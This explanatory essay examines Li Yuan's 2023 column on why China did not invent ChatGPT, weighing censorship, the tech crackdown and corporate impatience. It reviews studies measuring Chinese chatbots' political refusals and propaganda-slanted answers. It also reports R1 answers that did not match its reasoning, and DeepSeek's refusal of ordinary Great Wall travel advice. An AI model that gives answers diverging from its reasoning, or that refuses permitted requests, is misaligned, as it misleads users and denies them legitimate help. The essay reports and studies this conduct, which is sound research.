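# Li Yuan's 2023 column "Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT"

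## What the column argued and how it was received

On 17 February 2023 the New York Times published Li Yuan's column *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Yuan (2023) put most of the blame for China's failure to invent ChatGPT on the Chinese government's censorship, its growing hold over private companies and its campaign against the largest of them. She put less blame on the companies and their investors, who had wanted quick returns. The column also ran under the headline "Why Chatbots Like ChatGPT Weren't Invented in China", and The Straits Times of Singapore reprinted it.

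Yuan (her surname) writes The New New World, a Times column on technology, business and politics in China and the rest of Asia. She started at a Chinese state news agency, covering Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, then became a technology reporter and editor at the Wall Street Journal, according to The China Project's *After the protests, a glimmer of hope*. She also hosts Bumingbai ("I don't understand"), a Chinese-language podcast of uncensored interviews that she co-founded in May 2022. China blocked it from the second episode on, according to ChinaFile's *Bu Mingbai Podcast* (2023).

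### The mood in early 2023

A few years earlier, China had appeared to be ahead. Beijing had made AI a national priority in 2017 and put tens of billions of dollars into it, and Chinese researchers were soon publishing at least as many AI papers as Americans. Experts also argued that China's large population and the personal data it generated would be a built-in advantage in training models. Fortune (2023) recounted this history in August and wrote that ChatGPT had upended the order.

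OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Writing from Hong Kong, Fortune's Asia editor, Gordon (2023), admitted in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* to some jealousy of those who could use it. Many mainland users reached it anyway through offshore services or virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server abroad, according to *China Chases Chatbots*, an item on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site. By mid-February, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had all announced their own chatbots and the share prices of Chinese AI companies were soaring, Matsakis (2023) reported in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, published by the news site Semafor two days before Yuan's column.

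The excitement came with a good deal of self-reproach. A December post, *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (2022), began with the size of the market. Most Chinese companies sell mainly at home, so they spread development costs over a smaller business than American companies do. As a result, they pay developers less and have less profit to spend on research that takes years. Bao Yungang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote on the microblogging site Weibo about the need for visionary leaders, first-rate teams and a lot of money. Bao also credited much of OpenAI's success to its 2019 change from a non-profit to a company whose backers could earn up to 100 times their stake, as Ben Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

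### The argument

Yuan begins by writing that a few years earlier, China had been on course to challenge American dominance in AI, with plentiful data, ambitious entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and helpful policies. She then describes how ChatGPT shocked the country's technology entrepreneurs, many of whom concluded that China was far behind. She clearly agrees with them, but doesn't estimate how many months or years behind it was.

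In Li's own account of the industry, China's big internet companies were private and raised their money abroad from the 1990s on. The government mostly left them alone because it neither understood the internet nor expected it to become so powerful. By the mid-2010s the leading companies were worth about as much as their American counterparts. As proof of their strength, she cites the messaging app WeChat and the payment service Alipay, which in her view worked better than comparable American products.

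WeChat and Alipay are consumer services for mobile phones, quite different from a research laboratory's language model. Xiao Fang, a reporter at the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, emphasized that difference in an article that Zhang (2023) translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *China's ChatGPT Fever*. Xiao argued that the mobile boom had little to do with new technology, and that apps met needs for payments, credit and shopping because China lacked older infrastructure for them. If Xiao is right, the two services are weak evidence that the industry of 2015, left to itself, would have built something like ChatGPT.

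Yuan then writes that under Xi Jinping, Beijing went after some of the largest technology companies and the most prominent founders to make sure that nobody could rival the Communist Party's influence over Chinese society. It also took small stakes in some companies and seats on their boards, an arrangement often called a golden share. Yuan concludes that these measures tamed the industry's ambition and blunted its edge. The stakes and punishments are verifiable facts, but their effect on innovation is her inference, and she names no research project that a company gave up because of them.

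She also faults the companies. Even before the tech crackdown began in 2020, executives had concentrated on making money and avoided research with no revenue in sight, and the crackdown made them more cautious. She takes her figures from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an annual statistical survey of the field. In 2021, private investors put about $52.9 billion into American AI companies and $17.2 billion into Chinese ones. The United States had 299 newly funded AI companies that year, and China had 119.

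These numbers fit the claim only loosely, because they cover AI companies of every kind and exclude what Baidu and Google spent on internal research. Of the $93.5 billion invested worldwide in 2021, data management drew about $12.2 billion and medicine $11.3 billion, while language processing and customer support together drew about $4 billion. American companies were also ahead before the crackdown. Subtracting 2021 from the index's totals for 2013 to 2021 leaves roughly $96 billion for the United States and $45 billion for China, a ratio of a little over two to one, compared with three to one in 2021 alone. The wider lead is consistent with Yuan's account, but investment in Chinese companies still grew between 2020 and 2021, and a boom in American venture capital would have produced the same pattern.

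Yuan still considers the government the biggest obstacle, and censorship perhaps its "heaviest club". She reasons that a product like ChatGPT needs to learn from a wide range of text, and that a censored internet supplies less and less of it. She cites no measurements to support this. Her argument also assumes that Chinese developers depend on the Chinese web, but Matsakis noted that Baidu had reportedly trained its forthcoming Ernie Bot on Chinese and English material from both sides of the national firewall.

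Yuan does document how the rules burden companies. Citing Chinese media reports, she writes that Duolingo, a language-learning app, disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year over its content controls. Hao Peiqiang, a programmer and former entrepreneur in Tianjin, told her that internet products must either steer clear of speech or go through heavy censorship, which only large companies can afford. Hao had built products under the rules, so his account is firsthand testimony that bears on who can afford to launch one. Yuan also repeats a joke then popular in the industry, that machines must learn not only how to speak but "how not to speak", though this is evidence only of the mood.

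Yuan attributes the column's one forecast, that the gap with the United States would keep widening, to China experts and investors, who gave two reasons. The first was that many of the algorithms behind the leading models were not public, so Chinese companies would need time to develop their own. The second was computing power. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, and Yuan reports that people in the industry worried Washington might ban the export of further chips. She presents chips as a possible future obstacle, not as a reason ChatGPT had not come from China.

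Yuan's other statistic concerns patents. China had long boasted of how many it filed, and the number was large. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 62.1 per cent of AI patent applications in 2021, by Stanford HAI's count, and North America for about 17 per cent. Yuan counters with how often later patents cite an earlier one, a rough sign of its importance. In 2020 and 2021 the average Chinese AI patent received fewer citations than patents from the United States and many other developed countries, though two years is a short time for a patent to gather them. The figure probably comes from a different index, the *China Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which used data from the patent-analytics company PatSnap. Xu Chenggang, the economist the column relies on most, also worked on that report, so the statistic and his views may not be independent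 evidence.

Yuan's last argument concerns state-run research. She cites the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, which observed that Chinese policymakers were trying to manage and connect every step of innovation. Four days before the column appeared, Beijing's city government had promised to support companies building rivals to ChatGPT. According to Zhang, the white paper behind the promise also offered AI firms 15,880 public-sector datasets for training. Yuan doubts that such spending achieves much. Her main example is Wu Dao, a language model from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the academy had presented two years earlier as the largest in the world but which never caught on.

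Her account of Wu Dao's fate has support. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, used Wu Dao's second version as an example of how observers overrate China's AI. Its developers had released no paper and no public interface, he said, and people had stopped talking about it. The academy's overall standing was less clear. Matsakis reported that a Microsoft executive had just told journalists it was one of the three leading organisations in the field, beside Google's DeepMind and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI. These assessments can both be true, since a laboratory can do strong research without turning any of it into a product that people use.

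Yuan's second example is Pengcheng Laboratory, which the central government set up and which leads work on the national computing infrastructure. On its website she found a study session for the laboratory's Party members and a job notice whose first requirement was political soundness and adherence to Xi's doctrine. These are good evidence of what the laboratory requires of its staff but little evidence of the quality of their research, and the column provides no other evidence of that.

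### Xu Chenggang's part

Xu, a senior research scholar at the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, supplies the theory that connects these points. He told Yuan that no important technological product can be separated from the system in which people develop it. His example was Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, which he described as the kind of innovation that Chinese companies might no longer manage under the government's new limits on the industry. Douyin came out of an industry that already worked under censorship, though of a looser kind, so the example supports the claim that conditions had become worse since Douyin appeared, but it cannot show that censorship as such rules out inventive products.

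The column ends by returning to Xu, who in 1986 studied why the Soviet Union and China trailed the United States and Japan in computers. He concluded that innovation happens where people can follow their own interests and think freely. China now seemed to him to be repeating the Soviet experience. He thought central control could stifle growth and invention there too, and that national mobilisation would never match free development.

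Yuan gives Xu the last word and quotes nobody who disagrees with him, so the historical argument goes untested. An obvious objection to the parallel is that the Soviet Union had no private technology companies or venture capital, while the China she describes in her first paragraphs had plenty of both. She would presumably reply that the state was taking these away. The comparison depends on how far it had done so by early 2023.

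Xu went further elsewhere. In 2023 he predicted that censorship made Chinese language models as a whole unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. That forecast should not be attributed to Yuan. Xu has kept to the underlying theory since. In *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) accept that a party-state can mobilise resources and produce a "shining star", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example and Sputnik as its Soviet forerunner. But they argue that it cannot produce the long series of innovations, each building on the last, that an industrial revolution needs.

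### How the argument stood beside others

Many people who followed Chinese technology shared much of Yuan's diagnosis. Matsakis's list of obstacles from two days earlier also began with censorship and included the profit motive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Matsakis that open-ended research had a much longer tradition in the United States and that commercial pressure constrained Chinese companies more, which made a firm like OpenAI harder to start. Yuan made a similar point about executives and investors. Matsakis also listed the loss of talent, which Yuan left out: China produced around 30 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers, but most of them went on to live, study and work in the United States.

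There was less agreement on how long the lag would last. Sheehan expected Chinese laboratories to make something like ChatGPT fairly soon, though perhaps not quite as good, because new methods spread quickly from the first laboratory to the others. He also thought the chip controls were unlikely to hurt China much over the next few years. The same Microsoft executive who had praised the Beijing Academy put the American lead at months, not years. In 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had published GLM-130B, a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, though GPT-3 was two years old by then and a stronger successor was on its way. The experts and investors who told Yuan that the gap would widen were more pessimistic, and her column presented only their side of an open dispute.

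Chinese commentators disagreed with Yuan less about the problems than about their cause. Xiao Fang's article, which Zhang says attracted wide attention in China in the week of the column, complained as Yuan did that Chinese developers had too little good text to train on. Xiao cited a Peking University professor's figures for 2021: English accounted for 60.4 per cent of the content on the top ten million websites and Chinese for 1.4 per cent, although the two languages had similar numbers of users. But Xiao blamed companies like Baidu and ByteDance for filling the web with whatever killed time and brought in revenue, and for closing off their platforms so that nobody else could use the content. The translated passages of Xiao's article don't name censorship as a cause, but a reporter at a mainland outlet has little room to do so, and the omission doesn't show whether Xiao thought it was one.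 The barriers between platforms do exist, however, and would have left a Chinese chatbot short of text even without censorship.

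## Censorship: the claimed effect on chatbots and the measured one

Censorship could have held back a Chinese ChatGPT in two ways. Yuan stresses that a censored internet leaves developers with less and poorer text to train a model on. Rui Ma, founder of the investment consultancy Tech Buzz China, stressed the risk of releasing a chatbot in an interview with Matsakis. Nobody can fully predict what a chatbot will say, so a Chinese company can't release one as casually as an American company can. In the same article, Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, wondered how long Baidu's Ernie Bot would last before somebody got it to say something forbidden.

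If censorship holds back Chinese chatbots mainly through its effect on training data, Chinese models should be weaker even inside the laboratory, and on subjects far from politics. If it does so mainly through its effect on release, a company able to build a capable model might still launch it late, restrict it heavily, or decide it wasn't worth building.

### Where censorship enters a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, beginning with pretraining. The model predicts each next word (strictly, each word fragment) in an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters when the prediction is off. Most of the model's information about history, chemistry or programming comes from this stage, and the data route of censorship acts here. If Chinese websites have deleted every account of a protest, a model trained only on those websites cannot learn about it.

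Next, developers tune the model by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own attempts, which teaches it a tone and what to decline. Finally, the company offers the model as a service, where filters can check the user's question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The release route first affects whether a company launches at all, then pushes those that do towards heavier tuning and stricter filters.

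*Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early 2024 analysis by Yu, describes both of these later stages in Chinese practice. Developers tune their models to fit "core socialist values", and a keyword filter forces the user to restart the conversation when a banned name or topic turns up. According to its own technical report, DeepSeek had twenty people write test questions, including reworded ones meant to trick the model into an unsafe answer.

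Filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning about a subject, while filtering its output only hides what it has learned. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, kept nudity out of its training pictures, so the model "basically has no concept of nudity", the researcher Lennart Heim told The Wire China. Users later trained the model on nude pictures, and it learned the subject easily.

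### ChatYuan and Ernie Bot

ChatYuan, which some called the first Chinese version of ChatGPT, opened on 3 February 2023. Six days later it went offline with a notice that it had broken regulations, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?*. A second notice mentioned system maintenance and said the service would return soon. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP* puts the closure within three days of release.

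Users thought the cause was a widely shared screenshot in which ChatYuan listed China's economic problems, including a property bubble, weak investment and pressure on jobs, and concluded that the outlook was poor. It had also named Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. Yet ChatYuan already had a list of banned terms. Asked for its opinion of Xi Jinping, it replied that the question contained words that broke the rules. Such a list can block names but not a gloomy forecast made of ordinary words. One Weibo user guessed that a company with OpenAI's 500 employees would need 5,000 human censors in China.

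On 22 February, five days after Yuan's column, regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT, the Georgetown review reported. Any company that wanted to launch something similar had to notify officials first.

When Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March, its chief executive, Robin Li, showed only recorded sessions, admitted that the model was "not perfect" and said the market had demanded a release, according to ChinaFile. Many observers took the slow arrival of Chinese chatbots as proof of weak technology. Stars and Stripes (2023) pointed out that companies elsewhere didn't have to satisfy China's censors, and that smaller Chinese chatbots had gone offline almost at once because they offended the censors or couldn't handle the demand. The newspaper's tester found Ernie Bot obedient on the surface but, after some probing, saw signs of abilities equal to those of foreign competitors.

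Baidu opened its chatbot to the public at the end of August, after five months of admitting only invited users. Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, cited a report that regulatory approval had probably made the opening possible. Reporters from the news agency AFP tried the chatbot that week and got state-approved answers on taboo subjects and sometimes no answer, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). When asked whether Xinjiang or Tibet was a good place, the chatbot said it didn't yet know how to answer.

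Ernie Bot's five-month wait for release is the clearest sign that censorship can delay a chatbot's release, though Baidu may have used some of that time to improve a product it had itself called imperfect. The wait also came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fear of the censors could explain why nobody in China built such a chatbot first only if it deterred companies before then, and Ernie Bot's history offers no evidence about that.

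Chinese models also lagged behind ChatGPT in ability. *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023) reports that Qiu Xipeng, who led Fudan University's model Moss, said in May 2023 that Chinese models could match ChatGPT at conversation but fell short as tools for work. The researchers Liu interviewed named money and data as the obstacles. Yuan also complained about data, but this agreement doesn't settle whether censorship caused the shortage, since the closed platforms that Xiao Fang described would have produced one as well.

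### The rules of 2023

In April 2023, while Ernie Bot was still open only to invited users, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft called for "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible. A language model produces likely text, some of which is false, so no developer could have promised what the draft required.

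Chinese scholars objected openly, holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed specific changes to the draft, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied in private. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, adopted many of the suggestions. Singer and Sheehan link the retreat to the economy, which had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to the shock of ChatGPT. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, a position that indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

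The softened rules still require generative AI to uphold core socialist values and forbid it to incite separatism, harm the nation's image or call for the overthrow of the socialist system. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launch. Singer and Sheehan consider this highly burdensome, but later technical standards gave developers a clearer way to comply.

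A growing number of companies complied. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. These figures show that the approval system didn't close the market, and they seem to conflict with Hao Peiqiang's view that only large companies can afford censorship. But they are weaker evidence than they appear, because they don't include the projects that companies dropped or the size of the companies that registered services.

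Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason for the easing. A chatbot's slip about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. On that view, regulators came to see the danger that had worried Ma and Webster as manageable.

### The forecasts

The economist Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, argued in the South China Morning Post in May 2023 that large language models depend on information and that censorship would leave China with "small language models". In the article, *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, he conceded that nobody could measure the effect precisely. He instead cited the American organisation Freedom House, which in 2022 had given China 2 points out of 35 for limits on online content, against an average of 20 for the 70 countries in its survey.

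That score rates what people in China can read and post. It is a poor measure of what a Chinese model learns from, because a laboratory can collect text from outside the country, as Baidu reportedly did. Roach also cited a finding by the rating service NewsGuard that the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave more false information in Chinese than in English. This finding fits better with the idea that censorship affects chatbots through their training data, since no Chinese official supervised ChatGPT. But Chinese text is also much scarcer online than English text, which alone could have the same effect.

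Xu Chenggang predicted that Chinese models would probably not reach ChatGPT's level. ChinaFile quotes only a few words of his prediction, so it is unclear whether he meant only the models of the day or future ones as well. If ChatGPT's level means its level in 2023, Chinese models have long since passed it. In September 2023, the Language Log post *Chatbot censorship in China* went further and called the country's chatbots "certain to be inferior to those of free societies".

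The Georgetown review had reached a different conclusion in the weeks after ChatYuan's closure. It predicted, fairly accurately, that China would write rules to protect the Party's interests and then let its technology companies build chatbots under supervision. The review was less accurate about the data. It suggested that Chinese models might eventually be limited to information the Party had approved, but Yu observed a year later that their training sets still included text hostile to the Party, because varied data makes a model more capable.

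Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, argued in the South China Morning Post (*Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*) that censorship constrains only chatbots for the public. Her example was a Huawei model for coal mines, which monitors camera signals from mine cars and raises alarms. It doesn't generate opinions that could be censored, and the Interim Measures don't apply to it. Employees of Chinese technology companies told her that the government treated AI much more leniently than social media, and many firms were already outsourcing compliance to the contractors who censored their social platforms.

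Lu's forecast about Chinese AI in general has held up well. But it answers Yuan's question poorly, because ChatGPT is a chatbot for the public, the kind of product that Lu agreed was exposed. Shares of the speech-technology company iFlytek, for example, fell in October 2023 after users said one of its devices had generated an essay critical of Mao Zedong.

### What the tests measured

The effect of censorship through training data can be studied separately in American models, because their makers don't have to follow Chinese censorship rules. Fortune (2026) reported a comparison of these models' answers in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in 68.8 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for its Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. If language made no difference, the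 figure would be about 50 per cent. A wider audit with 6,051 prompts on 37 countries found the same tendency where the press was less free.

Another study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), compared answers in the simplified characters of mainland China with answers in the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and also found censorship bias in ChatGPT. So censored text does get into models and affect what they say about politics. These findings don't show that it makes models less capable. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were trained on this material, along with a great deal of other text, and were among the strongest models of their time.

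*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu 2026), published in PNAS Nexus, is the most careful measurement of censorship in Chinese models. (Xu is Xu Xu, a political scientist at Princeton, not Xu Chenggang.) Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Seven of the models dated from 2023, while DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o dated from 2025.

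The model from the start-up BaiChuan refused to answer 60.2 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM, which has academic origins, 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results for accuracy are less clear-cut. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.3 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Developers might have trained the model to avoid the truth, or its training data might have included so little about Liu that it made something up. Pan and Xu note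 that wrong answers can arise in both ways.

The researchers also tested whether gaps in Chinese text explained the refusals. If they did, the same model should answer much more freely in English. All the models refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 milder questions. Both results point to deliberate restriction more than to missing data or weak technology. The language test is imperfect because models carry some of what they learn in one language into another. The study also doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restricted Chinese model, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic background could also explain its openness.

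Three researchers at the University of Southern California tested R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. They asked it more than 600 questions that Beijing would consider sensitive. Siyi Zhou, one of the three, told ChinaFile that fewer than 2 per cent of the questions produced no answer, while over 11 per cent of the answers didn't match the reasoning or the question. She was more worried about answers that look neutral but repeat propaganda.

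Much of the gap between the 2 per cent and Pan and Xu's 36 per cent for DeepSeek is probably due to different definitions, since Pan and Xu count an apology or an "I cannot" as a refusal and the Californian researchers counted only a complete stop. The two studies also used different questions. The 11 per cent probably understates the slant, because comparing the reasoning with the answer misses cases where the reasoning already followed the official line.

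### Censored on politics, strong elsewhere

None of these tests measured whether censorship makes a model worse at anything except politics. The most telling comparison on that question comes from Pan and Xu. In their results, DeepSeek had the highest rate of wrong answers about Chinese politics and the second-highest rate of refusals, yet they write that the same company's R1 matched the most advanced American models.

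The stages of development explain how this is possible. Mathematics and code have little to do with the subjects that censors remove, and much of the relevant text is in English or in programming languages. Censorship also doesn't stop developers from checking a proof or running a program. Tuning a model to avoid Tiananmen applies to a narrow set of questions, and an equation contains nothing for a keyword filter to block. In *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* ("Innovation and censorship in Chinese large language models"), Ito and Takaguchi (伊藤 and 高口) found signs that Chinese developers were simultaneously pursuing higher scores on general tests and fewer answers to sensitive questions.

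Yu had found much the same in early 2024 with four Chinese models. ChatGPT gave the best answers overall, but Yi, from the start-up 01.AI, came close, and so did Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen on subjects that weren't sensitive. Answers got worse when a question touched politics. When asked whether China has the rule of law, Qianwen answered coherently on Hugging Face, a foreign site for sharing models, but on its Chinese platform it produced nonsense, including the phrase "the rule of Frosty" and the Chinese words for "tomato trade".

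In some models, little of the censorship seems to be in the parameters. Reddy (2026), in *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, put three political questions to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the Chinese developer's website, one question got a blank reply, another a security warning and the third a paragraph of state messaging. On servers outside China, the same model called the killings of June 1989 a massacre and gave a range of death tolls. Reddy ran each question only once. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, reported that GLM-5.2 had reached second place in a global ranking.

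Other companies' models have more of the censorship built in. DeepSeek's answers in Yu's test followed the Party line even on Hugging Face, and ChinaFile reports that some of R1's bias is hard to remove from a downloaded copy. Most business customers have little reason to care. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies want a model to answer questions such as where an order is, and that Taiwan seldom comes up.

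Yaqiu Wang, a University of Chicago fellow and expert on free speech in China, called this attitude short-sighted in the same ChinaFile article. In her view, censorship not only blocks certain answers but also shapes the material a model learns from, so falsehoods can spread into nonpolitical subjects and lower the quality of the whole model. High scores in mathematics can't refute this version of the training-data argument, because such tests would not reveal a distorted account of, say, an epidemic or the economy.

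In one small example of such spillover, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. The refusal looks more like the result of an overcautious filter or excessive tuning than of a gap in the training text, so it supports Wang's warning about other subjects but doesn't confirm her explanation. Wang doesn't measure the wider loss of quality. Any such loss has been small enough for Chinese models to reach the top of general rankings, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan's claim that censorship was the biggest obstacle to building them.

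## The crackdown, short-term investment and rival explanations

If censorship explains less than Yuan thought, the tech crackdown might explain more, because it could have discouraged the people who pay for research. A large language model costs a great deal before anyone knows whether it will be useful, so its backers need some confidence that they will still own the proceeds years later. If a founder saw, for illustration, a 10 per cent chance each year that the state would take the gains, a shopping feature that makes money after two years would have an 81 per cent chance of getting there untouched, while a research project that needs seven years would have a 48 per cent chance. Any fear of this kind discourages slow projects most, even if the state never touches the founder's own company.

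The blog post *Will China Generative AI catch up to US?* (2024) quotes a New York Times report's blunter claim that the crackdown "discouraged experimentation without government approval".

### The crackdown and its targets

In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised about $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed its shares in New York. Singer and Sheehan also cite the board seats that state bodies acquired in some companies (the golden shares in Yuan's column) and the ruin of the private tutoring industry.

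None of these cases concerned AI research, so any effect on language models had to come mainly through fear. Alibaba, which paid the record fine, provides a rough test. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Alibaba helped develop one in March 2021 and released three more that year, in April (the month of the fine), at the end of May and in October. Work on the first two must have begun before the fine, but the last appeared six months after it.

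So the crackdown didn't stop large-model research even at Alibaba, its best-known target. It may still have affected how much the company spent, or whether it considered turning a research model into a public chatbot. Alibaba cut the training of its April model, PLUG, from a planned 120 days to 35, but Ding and Xiao attribute that to limited computing power and don't mention politics.

### Why Beijing tightened when it did

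Singer and Sheehan see the crackdown as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen their control of technology when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government subsidised AI and hardly regulated it. The crackdown followed and lasted until late 2022, when the government began the loosening that led to the softened AI rules of 2023. Since early 2025 the signals have been mixed, because DeepSeek has restored the leadership's confidence while the economy is weak.

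On this reading, officials tightened in 2020 partly because they believed China had already caught up. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, so disruption looked bearable. Some in the Party thought strict regulation would help by steering companies towards more strategic uses of AI. But officials thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and hadn't seen what generative models could do.

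Singer and Sheehan largely agree with Yuan about the Party's motive, but they add that Beijing underestimated what it had to lose because it rated Chinese AI by the branches in which China led. Their cycle is based on only four periods, and they don't identify a language model that the crackdown delayed. The AI rules of those years probably didn't delay one either. The CAC's March 2022 regulation covered the algorithms that choose news and videos for users, and its rules on synthetic media date from January 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

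### Fighting over the same customers

Chinese commentators also blamed the industry's impatience, and most of them didn't trace it to the state. In the article that Zhang translated, Xiao Fang describes companies that had run out of new kinds of customer and moved into one another's markets. Tencent pushed into short video, Douyin into shopping and takeaway food, the map service Amap into taxis, and every platform offered consumer loans. Xiao calls this "involution", a common Chinese term for competition that intensifies without leaving anyone better off. Even companies that wanted to do research had to join in, and graduates of the best universities spent their days finding ways to keep users on an app.

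Xiao traces the habit to the growth of the mobile internet, well before 2020, and Yuan agrees that it came before the crackdown. It also outlasted the crackdown. Lin recounts in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024 and how Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 per cent price cut on its latest model. Fear of the state may have made executives more impatient for a while, as Yuan argues, but the crackdown can't be the main source of the habit.

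This impatience wasn't unique to China either. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, noted beside the translation that an early Facebook employee, Jeff Hammerbacher, had made the same complaint about talented Americans working on advertising. The United States had companies chasing clicks too, but it also had OpenAI. Jeffrey Ding told Asterisk that OpenAI and DeepMind had no commercial targets, while the best Chinese laboratories, such as Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tencent's, did. It made sense for them to invest in something like GPT-3 only after somebody else had shown that it worked. On this account, impatience kept Chinese companies from going first but didn't stop them from following. That is consistent with the price wars the same companies have fought over language models since 2024, as they once did over taxis and takeaways.

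A shortage of capital is a poor explanation for the earlier years. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, and American companies 38 per cent. By 2021 China's share of private AI investment was about 18 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. The two counts may not be comparable, and they don't show how much of the fall came before 2020. But Chinese start-ups had plenty of money in 2017, and the successes of that period were in facial recognition and other narrow products that already had buyers, including the government.

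### Explanations with little politics in them

Bao Yungang's complaint about vision, teams and money could apply to almost any organisation that didn't invent ChatGPT. Bao himself said that one could ask similar questions of Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Jiang's *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*. One could also ask them of Google, which hurried out a preview of its own chatbot, Bard, to a cool reception. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* suggests that Google, Amazon and Meta had been more cautious than OpenAI because they had other businesses and reputations to protect.

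Only one company could be first, and most of the others were in free countries with plenty of capital, so China's failure to be first needs no special explanation. Bao's comparison is less helpful in explaining why China was so far behind the leaders, which does need an explanation.

Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was harsher about Chinese companies, telling the newspaper Economic Observer that none of them was investing heavily in fundamental research or taking "the step from 0 to 1". *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, an engineer's post from December 2022, gives a reason for this beyond the smaller market and thinner profits. The engineer argued that Chinese companies had spent so long catching up that they accepted ideas in Google or Microsoft papers without question but ignored the same ideas from their own staff. Anyone with a new proposal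 had to say which customer would use it, how much money it would make, and why nobody else had thought of it. The engineer doubted that anyone could have answered those questions satisfactorily for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but conceded that someone could have for ChatGPT, because it was fairly easy to turn into a product. This makes ChatGPT a weaker example of the problem, although the questions would have been much harder to answer two years before the post was written.

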